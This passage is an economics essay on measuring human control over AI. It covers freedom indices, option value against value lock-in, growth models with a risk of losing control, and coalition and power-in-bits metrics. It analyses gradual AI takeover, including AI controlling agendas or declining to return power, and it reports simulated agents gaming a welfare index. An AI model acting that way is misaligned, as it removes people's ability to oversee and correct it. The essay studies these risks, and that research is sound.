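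### Elections without human control

Neither side's evidence would help much in detecting a quiet transfer of power to AI. Ministers and legislators might adopt whatever an AI system proposes because they no longer understand policy well enough to reject it. If elections stayed clean, ruling parties sometimes lost, term limits held and newspapers printed what they liked, Little and Meng's indicators would not change.

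V-Dem's electoral score would also stay about the same. Its liberal score might fall if experts decided that the legislature no longer restrained the executive. For example, if the electoral score were 0.9 and each of the three elements of the liberal score were 0.95, a drop to zero in the legislative element would lower the overall index from 0.85 to 0.64. But the experts would have to notice the change, and a legislature that still questioned ministers and amended bills might look as strong as ever, even if an AI wrote the questions and amendments.

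Freedom House comes closer, because it asks whether elected leaders actually determine government policy. It also asks whether outside forces dominate people's political choices and whether government is open. Scoring all three questions at zero would remove at most 12 points. Norway's Freedom House score would fall from 99 to 87, still above the 84 that the United States received for 2024. In a four-component index with a geometric mean, this would lower Norway's index score by about 3 per cent, and an increase of less than 5 per cent in each of the other three components would offset it.

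V-Dem already works with a project that covers online censorship and disinformation, and it could improve its questions by asking how often officials reject an AI's advice. Finding people who know the answer would be harder. Journalists can detect a stolen election more easily than they can tell whether a minister who signed a decree understood it.

### The UN's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the UN returned to measuring progress, this time without a freedom index. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by an independent group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP. They include life satisfaction, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care and the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, but none measures elections, civil liberties or political voice.

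The group names human rights as one of its three foundational principles and explicitly includes civic and political rights. But of its two human rights indicators, one measures discrimination or harassment and the other measures intimate partner violence. The group admits that its indicators for the principles give only a partial view, and it recommends qualitative monitoring alongside them. It also classes inclusive governance as an "enabler" of well-being and leaves it off the list of indicators, which covers only outcomes. This treats governance as a means to well-being, so the list excludes by design the idea that self-government is itself part of a good life.

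Politics probably played a part too. Many people the group consulted warned against politically sensitive or contested indicators. The group asks universities and civil society to do complementary work on human rights and governance, where governments may have conflicts of interest. This division of labour is sensible after what happened in 1991, but it keeps freedom out of the figures governments would publish every year.

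The group couldn't agree on a single headline index. One option it describes starts with household income, adjusts it for inequality, and then subtracts a penalty for each other dimension, such as health, on which a country falls below a benchmark like the median. The group would rather base the weights on people's preferences and calls equal weights "essentially arbitrary". If someone added political voice to this index, a democracy well above the median could lose much of that voice before incurring a penalty.

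The report mentions AI as a reason to look beyond GDP, because AI could speed up productivity growth while causing mass unemployment and spreading new weapons. It also warns that technology can concentrate political power. Yet its two indicators of how well institutions work are people's satisfaction with the public services they last used and their confidence in the civil service, and both might improve under a competent AI administration that nobody could remove.

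Member states have not yet decided what to do with the proposal. According to the United Nations, they met informally on 29 June 2026 to discuss the scope of the negotiations.

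## The option value of keeping values and institutions open to revision

Even a welfare index that includes a term for freedom leaves out whether people will be able to change their rulers or values later, when they may know better. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Option value gives people a reason to avoid lock-in even if they don't value self-government for its own sake.

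### What an irreversible step gives up

The idea of option value comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions about developing natural areas when the environmental costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. An owner who preserves a forest can still build on the land later, but one who builds can't bring the forest back if people later learn that it was worth keeping.

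Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, and each depends on whether the land is developed (1) or wild (0). B₂ also depends on θ, a fact that society learns only when the second period starts. If E is the average over the possible values of θ, developing now is worth

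B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving the land now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because society can wait to see θ and then pick the better use. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would settle both periods today, using averages, and would value preservation at only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is the difference between the last two amounts. It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the facts is on average at least as good as choosing before. It is zero if society will learn nothing that would change its choice. The benefits can be plain sums of money, so the result holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

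### An example with values instead of land

Suppose a society can fix today's values permanently, for instance by having AI systems enforce them. In this example, which uses invented figures, there is a 60 per cent chance that today's values are right. Fixing them makes the future worth 100 if they are right and 20 if they are wrong. Staying open to revision reduces that value by 10, because people spend longer arguing and deciding, but they discover the better values before society commits itself.

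| Choice | Worth if today's values are right (60%) | Worth if they are wrong (40%) | Average worth | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in now | 100 | 20 | 68 | 100 |
| Stay open and learn | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Stay open but learn nothing | 90 | 10 | 58 | 90 |

In the last row, society bears the loss from waiting and then adopts today's values anyway, since they are still its best guess. Learning raises the average from 58 to 90, so the option value is 32.

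In the consumption column, people are assumed to consume 100 under either set of values, minus the cost of staying open. A consumption-based measure therefore scores lock-in at 100 and openness at 90. Because it includes the whole cost of openness but none of the benefit, it would rank lock-in first even if today's values had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, or if staying open cost almost nothing.

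Putting consumption into Fisher's formula would not fix this. Consumption is the same under both sets of values, so nothing people learned could raise it, and the option value would be zero. An economist also can't simply add 32 to the score for openness. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, warns against treating this kind of option value as a separate component of value, because it is the gain from making decisions in a better order. To measure the harm of lock-in, a model has to make welfare depend on the values people live under and compare locking in now with waiting.

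Economists use "option value" for two different amounts. Fisher argued that his measure was equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Fisher's measure is the value of learning if society waits, which is 32 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, which is only 22, because lock-in would be 10 better than waiting if there were nothing to learn.

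The example can also show when lock-in would be the better choice. Staying open is worthwhile if

cost of staying open < 80 × (chance that today's values are wrong) × (chance that people find out).

The 80 is the difference in value between a good future and a bad one. If today's values have a 90 per cent chance of being right, the expected benefit of keeping them open to revision is at most 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so society should lock them in. If the chance is 60 per cent, people need at least a 31 per cent chance of discovering a mistake, if there is one, to justify that cost.

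Nobody has data on these probabilities. Estimates are scarce even for forests and lakes. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than three-quarters of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

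The general result is also weaker when society can undo a decision at some expense. In the original model, the prospect of better information always favours the more flexible choice. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that this depends on assuming that a step is either free or impossible to undo. If the cost of adjustment rises smoothly, better information may favour either choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the original result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Value lock-in is close to the extreme case that Arrow and Fisher assumed, whereas an ordinary law on AI is not, because a later parliament could repeal it at some expense.

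### Flexibility and the number of options

People may change what they want without learning that they were wrong. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus when they will pick one item later. Someone who prefers flexibility likes a menu at least as much as any part of it, and may like two menus combined better than either alone. Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, such a person acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

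the sum, over all future tastes s, of the highest u(x, s) for any item x on the menu.

She doesn't have to write the list down or even be aware of it. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) note that Kreps later reinterpreted his theory as a model of contingencies that people can't foresee. This makes the theory suitable for thinking about values, since nobody today can list the moral arguments of the next century.

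Other economists value a larger set of choices for its own sake. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for judging which of two sets offers more freedom:

- Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

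Each axiom sounds harmless, but together they allow sets to be ranked only by the number of options they contain, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle". By the first axiom, having only x offers as much freedom as having only y. By the third, adding another option z to both keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer the same freedom, and the second axiom ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

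Suppose a society could have representative government, direct democracy, or a system that fills every office in alphabetical order of surname. These systems are worth 10, 3 and 1, respectively, by today's tastes. There is an even chance that tastes will change, making the systems worth 2, 9 and 1 instead.

| Systems that people can still choose | Best system by today's tastes | Average over future tastes (Kreps) | Number of options (Pattanaik and Xu) |
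|---|---|---|---|
| Representative only | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Representative or direct | 10 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Representative or alphabetical | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 10 | 9.5 | 3 |

On Kreps's account, direct democracy is worth keeping available even though nobody wants it yet, but the alphabetical system is not. Counting options gives both the same weight. It also implies that ten one-party states with different flags would offer five times as much freedom as a choice between a democracy and a monarchy. One remedy is to measure how much the options differ, but Martin van Hees finds difficulties with that too in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that an option adds no intrinsic value if every rational person would like it less than those already available. That rules out simple counting, at least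 as a measure of freedom's value.

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare lists of hospitals open to two otherwise identical people. Respondents said which list offered more freedom, which had the best hospital, and which was better overall. Most judged freedom as if they were counting hospitals, but gave more weight to quality when judging which was better overall. When one list offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better, respondents preferred it in 48 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent did so at least once. This suggests that many people value choice for its own sake, though respondents were judging other people's lists and gave up nothing themselves.

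Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, explain that flexibility and freedom of choice can favour the same policy for different reasons. Flexibility is useful because people may change their minds or find that an option has disappeared. Someone who values freedom of choice would want a larger set of options even if she knew what she would pick.

If Forethought's dictator can fix people's future tastes, they gain nothing from flexibility in Kreps's sense, which is valuable because people are uncertain about their future tastes. But the values he gives them might still be wrong, so the chance to find that out is still worth something.

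### Mistakes that people could not see

In "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two reasons to think that today's values probably include a grave mistake. First, almost every past society did terrible things that most of its members thought acceptable, such as keeping slaves, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. Second, a society can be wrong about many separate questions, such as who counts morally, what is good for them and what people owe to strangers. If it had a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of being right on all ten.

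People may object that moral progress has made past errors a poor guide to present ones. Ending slavery did remove an enormous error, but many people in earlier centuries also believed they had left barbarism behind, so feeling sure is weak evidence of being right. A stronger objection is that mistakes vary in size. A society that is wrong on one question in ten may still be quite good, and a future worth only 20 out of 100 would require a much worse mistake.

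Williams concludes that society should put more effort into finding its mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them. Ord's proposal in *The Precipice* is more ambitious. He wants humanity, once it has made itself safe from existential catastrophe, to begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before taking any major step it can't reverse. He guesses that this would be worth spending centuries on. People would go on with their ordinary lives in the meantime.

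MacAskill supports the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* but treats it as an ideal that the world can only approach. In practice, he aims for a "morally exploratory" world, where societies try different ways of living and better ideas tend to win through argument. That last condition is hard to meet, because an idea can also spread when its supporters have more children, more money or better software. A long period of openness would then favor the values with the strongest backing rather than the best values.

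### Slower adoption when damage may be permanent

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors but may be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to go back to the old one, so the damage continues. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later, as years without a disaster make the technology look safer.

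For example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, we would lower our estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous to about 8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Private firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

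The damage in this model comes from misuse and counts as a cost to set against output. A peaceful loss of human control would not count unless it brought such a cost. An economist could reinterpret the damage as the harm of living under the wrong values, but that harm would be harder to detect than a disaster, because people who live comfortably under mistaken values may never notice anything wrong. Ten years without apparent harm would then be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

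### Drift, entrenchment and delay

Open institutions can also get worse. In the example, staying open always leads to the better values. Suppose instead that, whatever society believes today, staying open has some chance of leading to bad values, worth 20 before the cost of waiting. Lock-in becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 27.5 per cent. In 1933, under heavy intimidation, Germany's parliament used its legal powers to let Hitler's government make laws without it. A society that stays open might likewise end up under somebody else's lock-in.

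This danger is a reason to entrench some rules, and people often have good reason to limit their own later choices. Dekel and colleagues extended Kreps's theory to cover people who prefer a shorter menu because they expect to be tempted. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. MacAskill calls it a paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

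The paradox is less troubling than it sounds, because a rule that protects elections and free speech fixes how people decide but leaves most of what they decide open. Even the German constitution lets the German people replace it with one they freely adopt. But such rules aren't neutral, since they exclude anyone whose values require silencing heretics. Some substantive commitments also seem worth entrenching. If we are 99 per cent sure that slavery is wrong, keeping the question open is worth less than one unit under the formula, while a permanent ban would greatly benefit people who might be enslaved.

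The harm from delay depends on what is delayed. If AI halved the death rate, as it may in Jones's second model, then each year without it, about one person in 200 would die who would otherwise have lived. That is a strong argument against postponing medical AI, but not against postponing a decision about who will rule forever. The two are hard to separate only if the same system would both improve medicine and settle who rules. The OECD chapter points out that waiting can do irreversible damage, as when governments postpone action on global warming. Postponing lock-in could do the same if a rival used the time to seize power, which is presumably one reason Ord wants humanity to reach safety first.

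Discounting makes a long wait look much less attractive. Suppose society lives under today's values while it reflects, and learns the truth only at the end. In the example, a planner who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year would accept the cost of 10 only if the wait were no longer than about 116 years. At 3 per cent, the limit is about 39 years. Reflecting for several centuries therefore makes sense only to someone who gives distant generations nearly the same weight as people alive today.

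Option value is a reason to keep decisions open to revision, but it doesn't settle who should revise them. An AI ruler that kept looking for its own moral mistakes and corrected them would preserve most of the option value, even if people had no say. Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia depends on an AI of roughly this kind. But if the AI's method of looking for mistakes were flawed, nobody else could correct it. If people kept the power to overrule the AI, they would have a chance to catch the error, though they might also overrule the AI when it was right.

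## Human control as a variable or constraint in growth models

People can overrule a mistaken AI only while they still have control. Economists who want growth models to reflect this have little earlier work to build on. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, slides for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Korinek (2026) describes AI progressing through four stages. It first calculates for people who decide, then recommends actions that people approve, then decides within objectives that people set, and finally interprets or sets objectives itself. He thinks AI is moving rapidly from recommending to deciding, as in algorithmic trading. He writes that economists have thought a lot about AI that calculates or recommends but have "barely begun" on AI that decides.

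Korinek also points out that governments, companies and markets developed "interests of their own" long before AI. A model of human control should therefore assume only that people could have less control than they do today, not that they have complete control now.

### Three ways to include control

Let A stand for the amount of control people have. An economist can add it to a growth model in three main ways.

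| Form | Data it requires | Effect on the speed of AI adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Part of utility, u(c, A) | A scale for control, and how much consumption people would give up for it at different levels of both | Slows adoption by degrees; enough growth may make up for lost control |
| Floor, A ≥ Ā | Whether control is above the floor, and how each use of AI changes it | None until control reaches the floor, then a halt until control recovers |
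| Stock that delegation runs down and effort rebuilds | How fast control falls and recovers, and the level below which it can't recover | Limits delegation to what effort can offset, with a margin for error |

Perrier's welfare function is a general version of the utility form. It depends on a person's goods, her rights and the state of society's institutions, but it doesn't specify how much of one input makes up for a loss of another. An economist would have to estimate that before using the function to choose a speed of adoption.

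A growth model can set a floor, or minimum level, for human control without an exchange rate between control and consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes floors for agency, which cover freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave and the right to appeal to a human. Under this proposal, economic gains can't make up for falling below a floor. Ruan argues that objectives limited to consumption, utility or survival, including the one in Jones's model, leave much of a good life unspecified. But Ruan gives no equations and doesn't set levels for the floors, which Ruan wants democratic and professional bodies to justify.

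Modeling control as a stock matters when people lose control by getting out of practice. Suppose that control starts at 100, delegation to AI removes 6 points a year, and training and oversight restore 4, but only while control is at least 40. Control then falls by 2 points a year. If people stop delegating after 20 years, when control is at 60, they can restore it fully in another ten. If they wait until year 31, control has fallen to 38 and training and oversight can no longer restore it. Consumption might grow smoothly throughout, with no sign of the problem. If delegation removed only 4 points a year, control would stay at 100 and society could keep using AI indefinitely.

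Each form implies a shadow price of control, which is what people should be willing to pay for a little more of it even though nobody sells it. In the utility form, this is the consumption that would make up for losing one unit of control. With a floor, the shadow price is zero while control is well above the floor. Once the floor binds, the price is the growth society gives up by not letting control fall further. In the stock form, the price includes the value of being able to recover lost control, so it can rise steeply near the threshold. A government could use the shadow price to set a tax on AI systems that take over decisions from people.

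### Jones's model with a chance of losing control

Jones's stopping rule is simple enough to extend. He doesn't make this extension, and its figures are illustrative. Suppose that each year of AI use carries a probability κ that people permanently lose control, and that losing it removes a share φ of their flow utility. For one person, expected utility becomes

EU = e^(−δT) × [1 − φ(1 − e^(−κT))] × u(c₀ × e^(gT)) / ρ.

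The term in square brackets is new. The chance that people have lost control after T years is 1 − e^(−κT), and in that case they keep a fraction 1 − φ of their utility. The model is the same as Jones's when φ is 0, while at φ = 1 life without control is worth no more than death.

Take growth of 10 per cent a year, with δ and κ both at 1 per cent. The first year of AI use permanently raises consumption by about 10 per cent. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the 1 per cent risk of extinction costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption. The 1 per cent risk of losing control costs φ times as much. Society should start only if the gain is larger than both costs together:

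g > (δ + φκ) × v(c₀).

When φ is one half, losing control adds a cost of 3 per cent, which leaves a net gain of 1 per cent. When φ is two thirds, it adds 4 per cent and the gain disappears. If society does start, it should stop when

v(c) = g / (δ + h), where h = φκe^(−κT) / (1 − φ + φe^(−κT)).

Here h is the expected loss from another year's risk to control, as a share of the expected utility that people still have.

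| Share of utility lost with control (φ) | Years of AI use, log utility | Chance that survivors have lost control, log utility | Years of AI use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 33% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 28% | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7% | 0.9 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, a planner with log utility who ignores control accepts a one-in-three chance that the survivors will be powerless. But control has to be very valuable for a planner to avoid using AI altogether. With log utility, losing two thirds of today's utility is as bad as losing 98 per cent of consumption, or 80 per cent with γ = 2.

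The result also depends on how quickly people lose control. If κ is 5 per cent instead of 1, society should refuse AI once φ exceeds about 13 per cent. If people lose control as soon as they adopt AI, the limit with log utility is 10.5 per cent. Below that limit, society should use AI for the full 40 years, because further use can't make people lose control a second time, whereas gradual loss of control can be a reason to stop sooner.

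The formula is too favourable to AI in one respect, because it assumes that society stops using AI at T even if people have already lost control. A powerless population might be unable to stop. If AI use continued for another 50 years with the same yearly risk, the survivors would face a further 39 per cent chance of extinction. Losing control would then be harmful even if φ were zero.

### What control is worth, and what a limit implies

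In this model, the shadow price of control at the start is φ × v(c). If φ is one half, people should give up about 3 per cent of their consumption every year to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing control. With log utility, people ten times as rich should give up about 4.2 per cent, because φ is a share of utility and the loss therefore grows as life gets better. The surveys of Adserà and colleagues fit a fixed loss of utility better, in which case people would give up the same share of consumption however rich they were.

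A planner could instead leave φ out and limit the risk of losing control. An absolute floor on control would rule out AI in this model, because even a day's use carries some risk. If the limit is 10 per cent and κ is 1 per cent, society can use AI for about 10.5 years. With log utility, the limit cuts use from 40 years to about 10.5, and raising it to 11 per cent would be worth about 3.3 per cent of consumption. With γ = 2, society would stop after 4.5 years anyway, so the limit has no effect and its shadow price is zero.

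A limit also gives developers a reason to make AI easier to control. Halving κ would double the permitted time to 21 years. But choosing a limit still puts a value on control. With log utility, a planner who sets the limit at 10 per cent makes the same choice as one who believes φ is about 0.44.

### Models in which abilities run down

Several models from 2026 have something like the stock form, although in most of them the stock is knowledge or skill. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar 2026), good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a person's own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn gain this personal knowledge and also add a little to the shared stock. Accurate AI advice replaces the personal knowledge, so people make less effort and the shared stock shrinks. If their effort responds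 strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

Welfare in this model is highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, so a government might want to limit accuracy even if better AI were free. Helping people share what they know always raises welfare. However, people in the model don't value control for its own sake. The harm comes from worse decisions, so a consumption-based measure could eventually detect it.

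*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI, although the result depends heavily on this response. It also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge and considers the proposed remedy politically unworkable. These are serious objections to the forecast of collapse, but they don't affect the case for better ways of sharing human knowledge, which the critique also supports.

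*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents another model with a threshold, in which people build up their ability to adapt by exploring for themselves. AI can help them finish a task faster while slowing the growth of that ability. Above a critical level of AI assistance, the ability always falls to zero. Below that level, it can stay high only if it starts above a minimum. Reducing AI use therefore restores the ability only if people still have enough of it left.

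*The enrichment paradox* (2026) adds that perfectly reliable AI would make people most vulnerable in the long run, because they would never have to practise. It recommends drills in which people work without AI, much as American aviation regulators recommend that pilots do more manual flying. The threshold in its model is a hypothesis, but researchers could test the model by taking AI away and checking whether people regain their skills more slowly than they lost them.

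The conflict between growth and control is most direct in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), although the growth in question is that of the human population. In this model, natural selection favours a particular share of independence from AI:

share = (probability that AI fails) / (cost of independence), up to a maximum of 1.

The probability covers one human generation, which may include many generations of AI. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is then 9.6 per cent. If independence costs 0.3, the share that maximizes growth is 32 per cent. That may be too little for people to keep effective control, so a society that wanted to stay in control would need to set a separate minimum share.

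### Counting who can decide

All of these models need a measure of control, and skill is only part of control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure collective control directly, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Their report for RAND, an American research organization, is about decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a choice when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

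Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. It can replace people in decision-making roles, gain decision-making power of its own, or control which options people get to consider. The next table illustrates these three ways with an invented board that passes proposals by majority vote.

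| Board | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, but an AI chooses the proposals | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, people hold every seat but can't pass anything the AI has left off the agenda. A regulator who counted only voters would see no change from the first row. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know which options were missing.

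Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human junta or a group that decides everything unanimously. The end state is a loss of human control only if the coalition consists of AI systems or can't act without them.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. He and Moon recommend setting a floor on human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. They also want organizations to check whether human decision-making could be restored, which would help show how close those organizations are to a threshold.

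Coalitions show who could decide but not whether they do. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each AI handles. A low override rate is ambiguous, though, because people would also rarely override an AI that was nearly always right. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decisions.

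### Scores based on work and wages

The Human Utility Factor (HUF) already has a term called agency. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, defines it as

HUF = Agency × Wellbeing × Economic Stability.

But agency here is the product of three economic factors, none of which depends on whether people can vote: how much of the working time that AI saves goes to family and rest, the share of people with jobs, and whether wages cover the cost of living.

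Kandasamy multiplies the terms so that one can't compensate for another but, as with a geometric mean, multiplying prevents this only when a term falls to zero. In the scenario based on Canada, the best policy automates about 20 hours of work a week and raises HUF by about half. If people split the time they gain evenly between family and rest, agency falls from 0.95 to 0.72 under Kandasamy's formulas, while wellbeing almost doubles. The country counts as a success by this score because the gain in wellbeing more than makes up for the lost agency.

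Kandasamy also ran simulations in which AI agents learned to maximize HUF. The agents found policies that combined heavy automation with little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the purpose of the index. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs its own floor, and the same reasoning implies that human control needs one too.

An earlier attempt uses wages alone. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income:

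P = (human labour income) / (human labour income + AI labour income).

If people earned 600 billion dollars and AI systems did work worth 400 billion, P would be 0.6. Stiefenhofer shows P falling towards zero as AI does more of the work, but the speed of the fall comes from his assumption that wages decline exponentially. National accounts could supply some of the data for P, which is an advantage over most other measures. But P is a poor guide to political control. It would be 1 for every dictatorship before AI, because people did all the work, and 0 for a fully self-governing democracy whose citizens owned all its AI and lived on the profits.

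### Power in bits

Jobs and wages play no direct part in another measure of human power, which two researchers designed as an objective for AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, roughly count the goals a person could achieve if she pursued them:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability of achieving the goal)².

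The unit is bits, and someone who can choose any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit and a choice between two coin tosses as 0.

The AI doesn't have to know what people actually want. The measure would therefore record a loss for the population in Forethought's example, which is designed to endorse its dictator, because those people couldn't remove him if they wanted to.

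In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) score the power of a whole population with a formula that gives most weight to the people with least power. In a simple version, two people with 3 bits of power each have a combined score of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the score is slightly below zero. Adding an all-powerful person does not change the score. The objective also covers power at later dates, so a permanent loss would count for more than a temporary one. Heitzig and Potham argue from stylized examples that an AI pursuing this objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

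One weakness of the measure as a score for political control is that it treats all goals alike. Like Pattanaik and Xu's way of counting options, it ranks a choice among ten one-party states that differ only in their flags (3.3 bits) above a choice between a democracy and a monarchy (1 bit).

The other weakness is that the measure can rate a dictatorship above an election. Suppose that the only open question is which of two parties will govern, and that each of a million other voters is equally likely to support either. Whatever one voter does, each party wins with a probability of about one half, so her power is about log₂(½² + ½²), or −1 bit. If a dictator cancels the election and installs one party for certain, her power rises to log₂(1² + 0²), or 0 bits. This happens because the measure covers what each person can achieve alone, while people exercise political control mainly together.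 Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions are better suited to elections, and power in bits to private life.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment by subtracting what a person achieves with AI advice from what she could have achieved without it. It judges both by her original goals, so an AI can't hide the loss by changing what she wants. But if she could reach 60 on her own and reaches 80 by obeying an excellent adviser, the index is −20, which counts as a gain. An index like this would therefore miss the disempowerment of people who live comfortably under a benevolent AI.

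### Objections to including control

The most common objection will probably be that nobody can measure control well enough. Moon and Boudreaux acknowledge that there are no widely accepted metrics. Companies mostly measure their AI systems rather than people's power over them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, xAI tests its models for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, while the Korean company NAVER reviews its models' capabilities after major improvements. Neither practice would show whether a government department could still do its work without AI.

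The objection is strongest against the utility form, which needs a precise scale, while a floor needs much less precision. A hospital can test whether its doctors could run a ward for a day without AI, and a parliament can check whether its staff could write a budget without it. The stock form is the hardest to estimate because the surest way to find the threshold is to cross it. Small experiments could help, such as taking AI away from a few offices for a month and measuring how well they recover.

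The laboratory premium for a single decision implies a φ of about 0.02, while American answers to the survey by Adserà and colleagues imply about 0.37. With log utility, the first gives 38 years of AI use and the second 15. Critics can therefore also call φ arbitrary. But leaving control out means setting φ at exactly zero, for which there is even less evidence, and Jones made up his values of δ too. It would be more honest to report the φ at which the advice changes and let readers judge whether control is worth that much.

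Other models also depend on a value judgement that data cannot settle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a weight, λ, for what AI systems consume without human verification. Setting λ to 0 counts this consumption as pure waste, while setting it to 1 treats the AI systems as humanity's legitimate successors, so that even a collapse in human consumption can be acceptable.

Another objection is that human decisions slow growth, as Growiec and Prettner assume. This is a real loss, and the extended model can weigh it. Suppose that keeping people in charge removes the risk of losing control but lowers growth from 10 to 8 per cent, and that extinction risk stays at 1 per cent a year. With log utility, people should accept the slower growth if φ is above about 0.27. If growth falls to 7 per cent, the threshold rises to about 0.44. If it falls to 6 per cent or less, keeping people in charge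 is no better than not using AI at all.

These comparisons assume that one planner chooses for everyone. A country that accepted slower growth on its own might lose influence to rivals that did not, and its people could then lose control to foreign AI systems rather than domestic ones. A floor would therefore be easier to maintain if other countries adopted it too, and each would need a way to check that the others complied.
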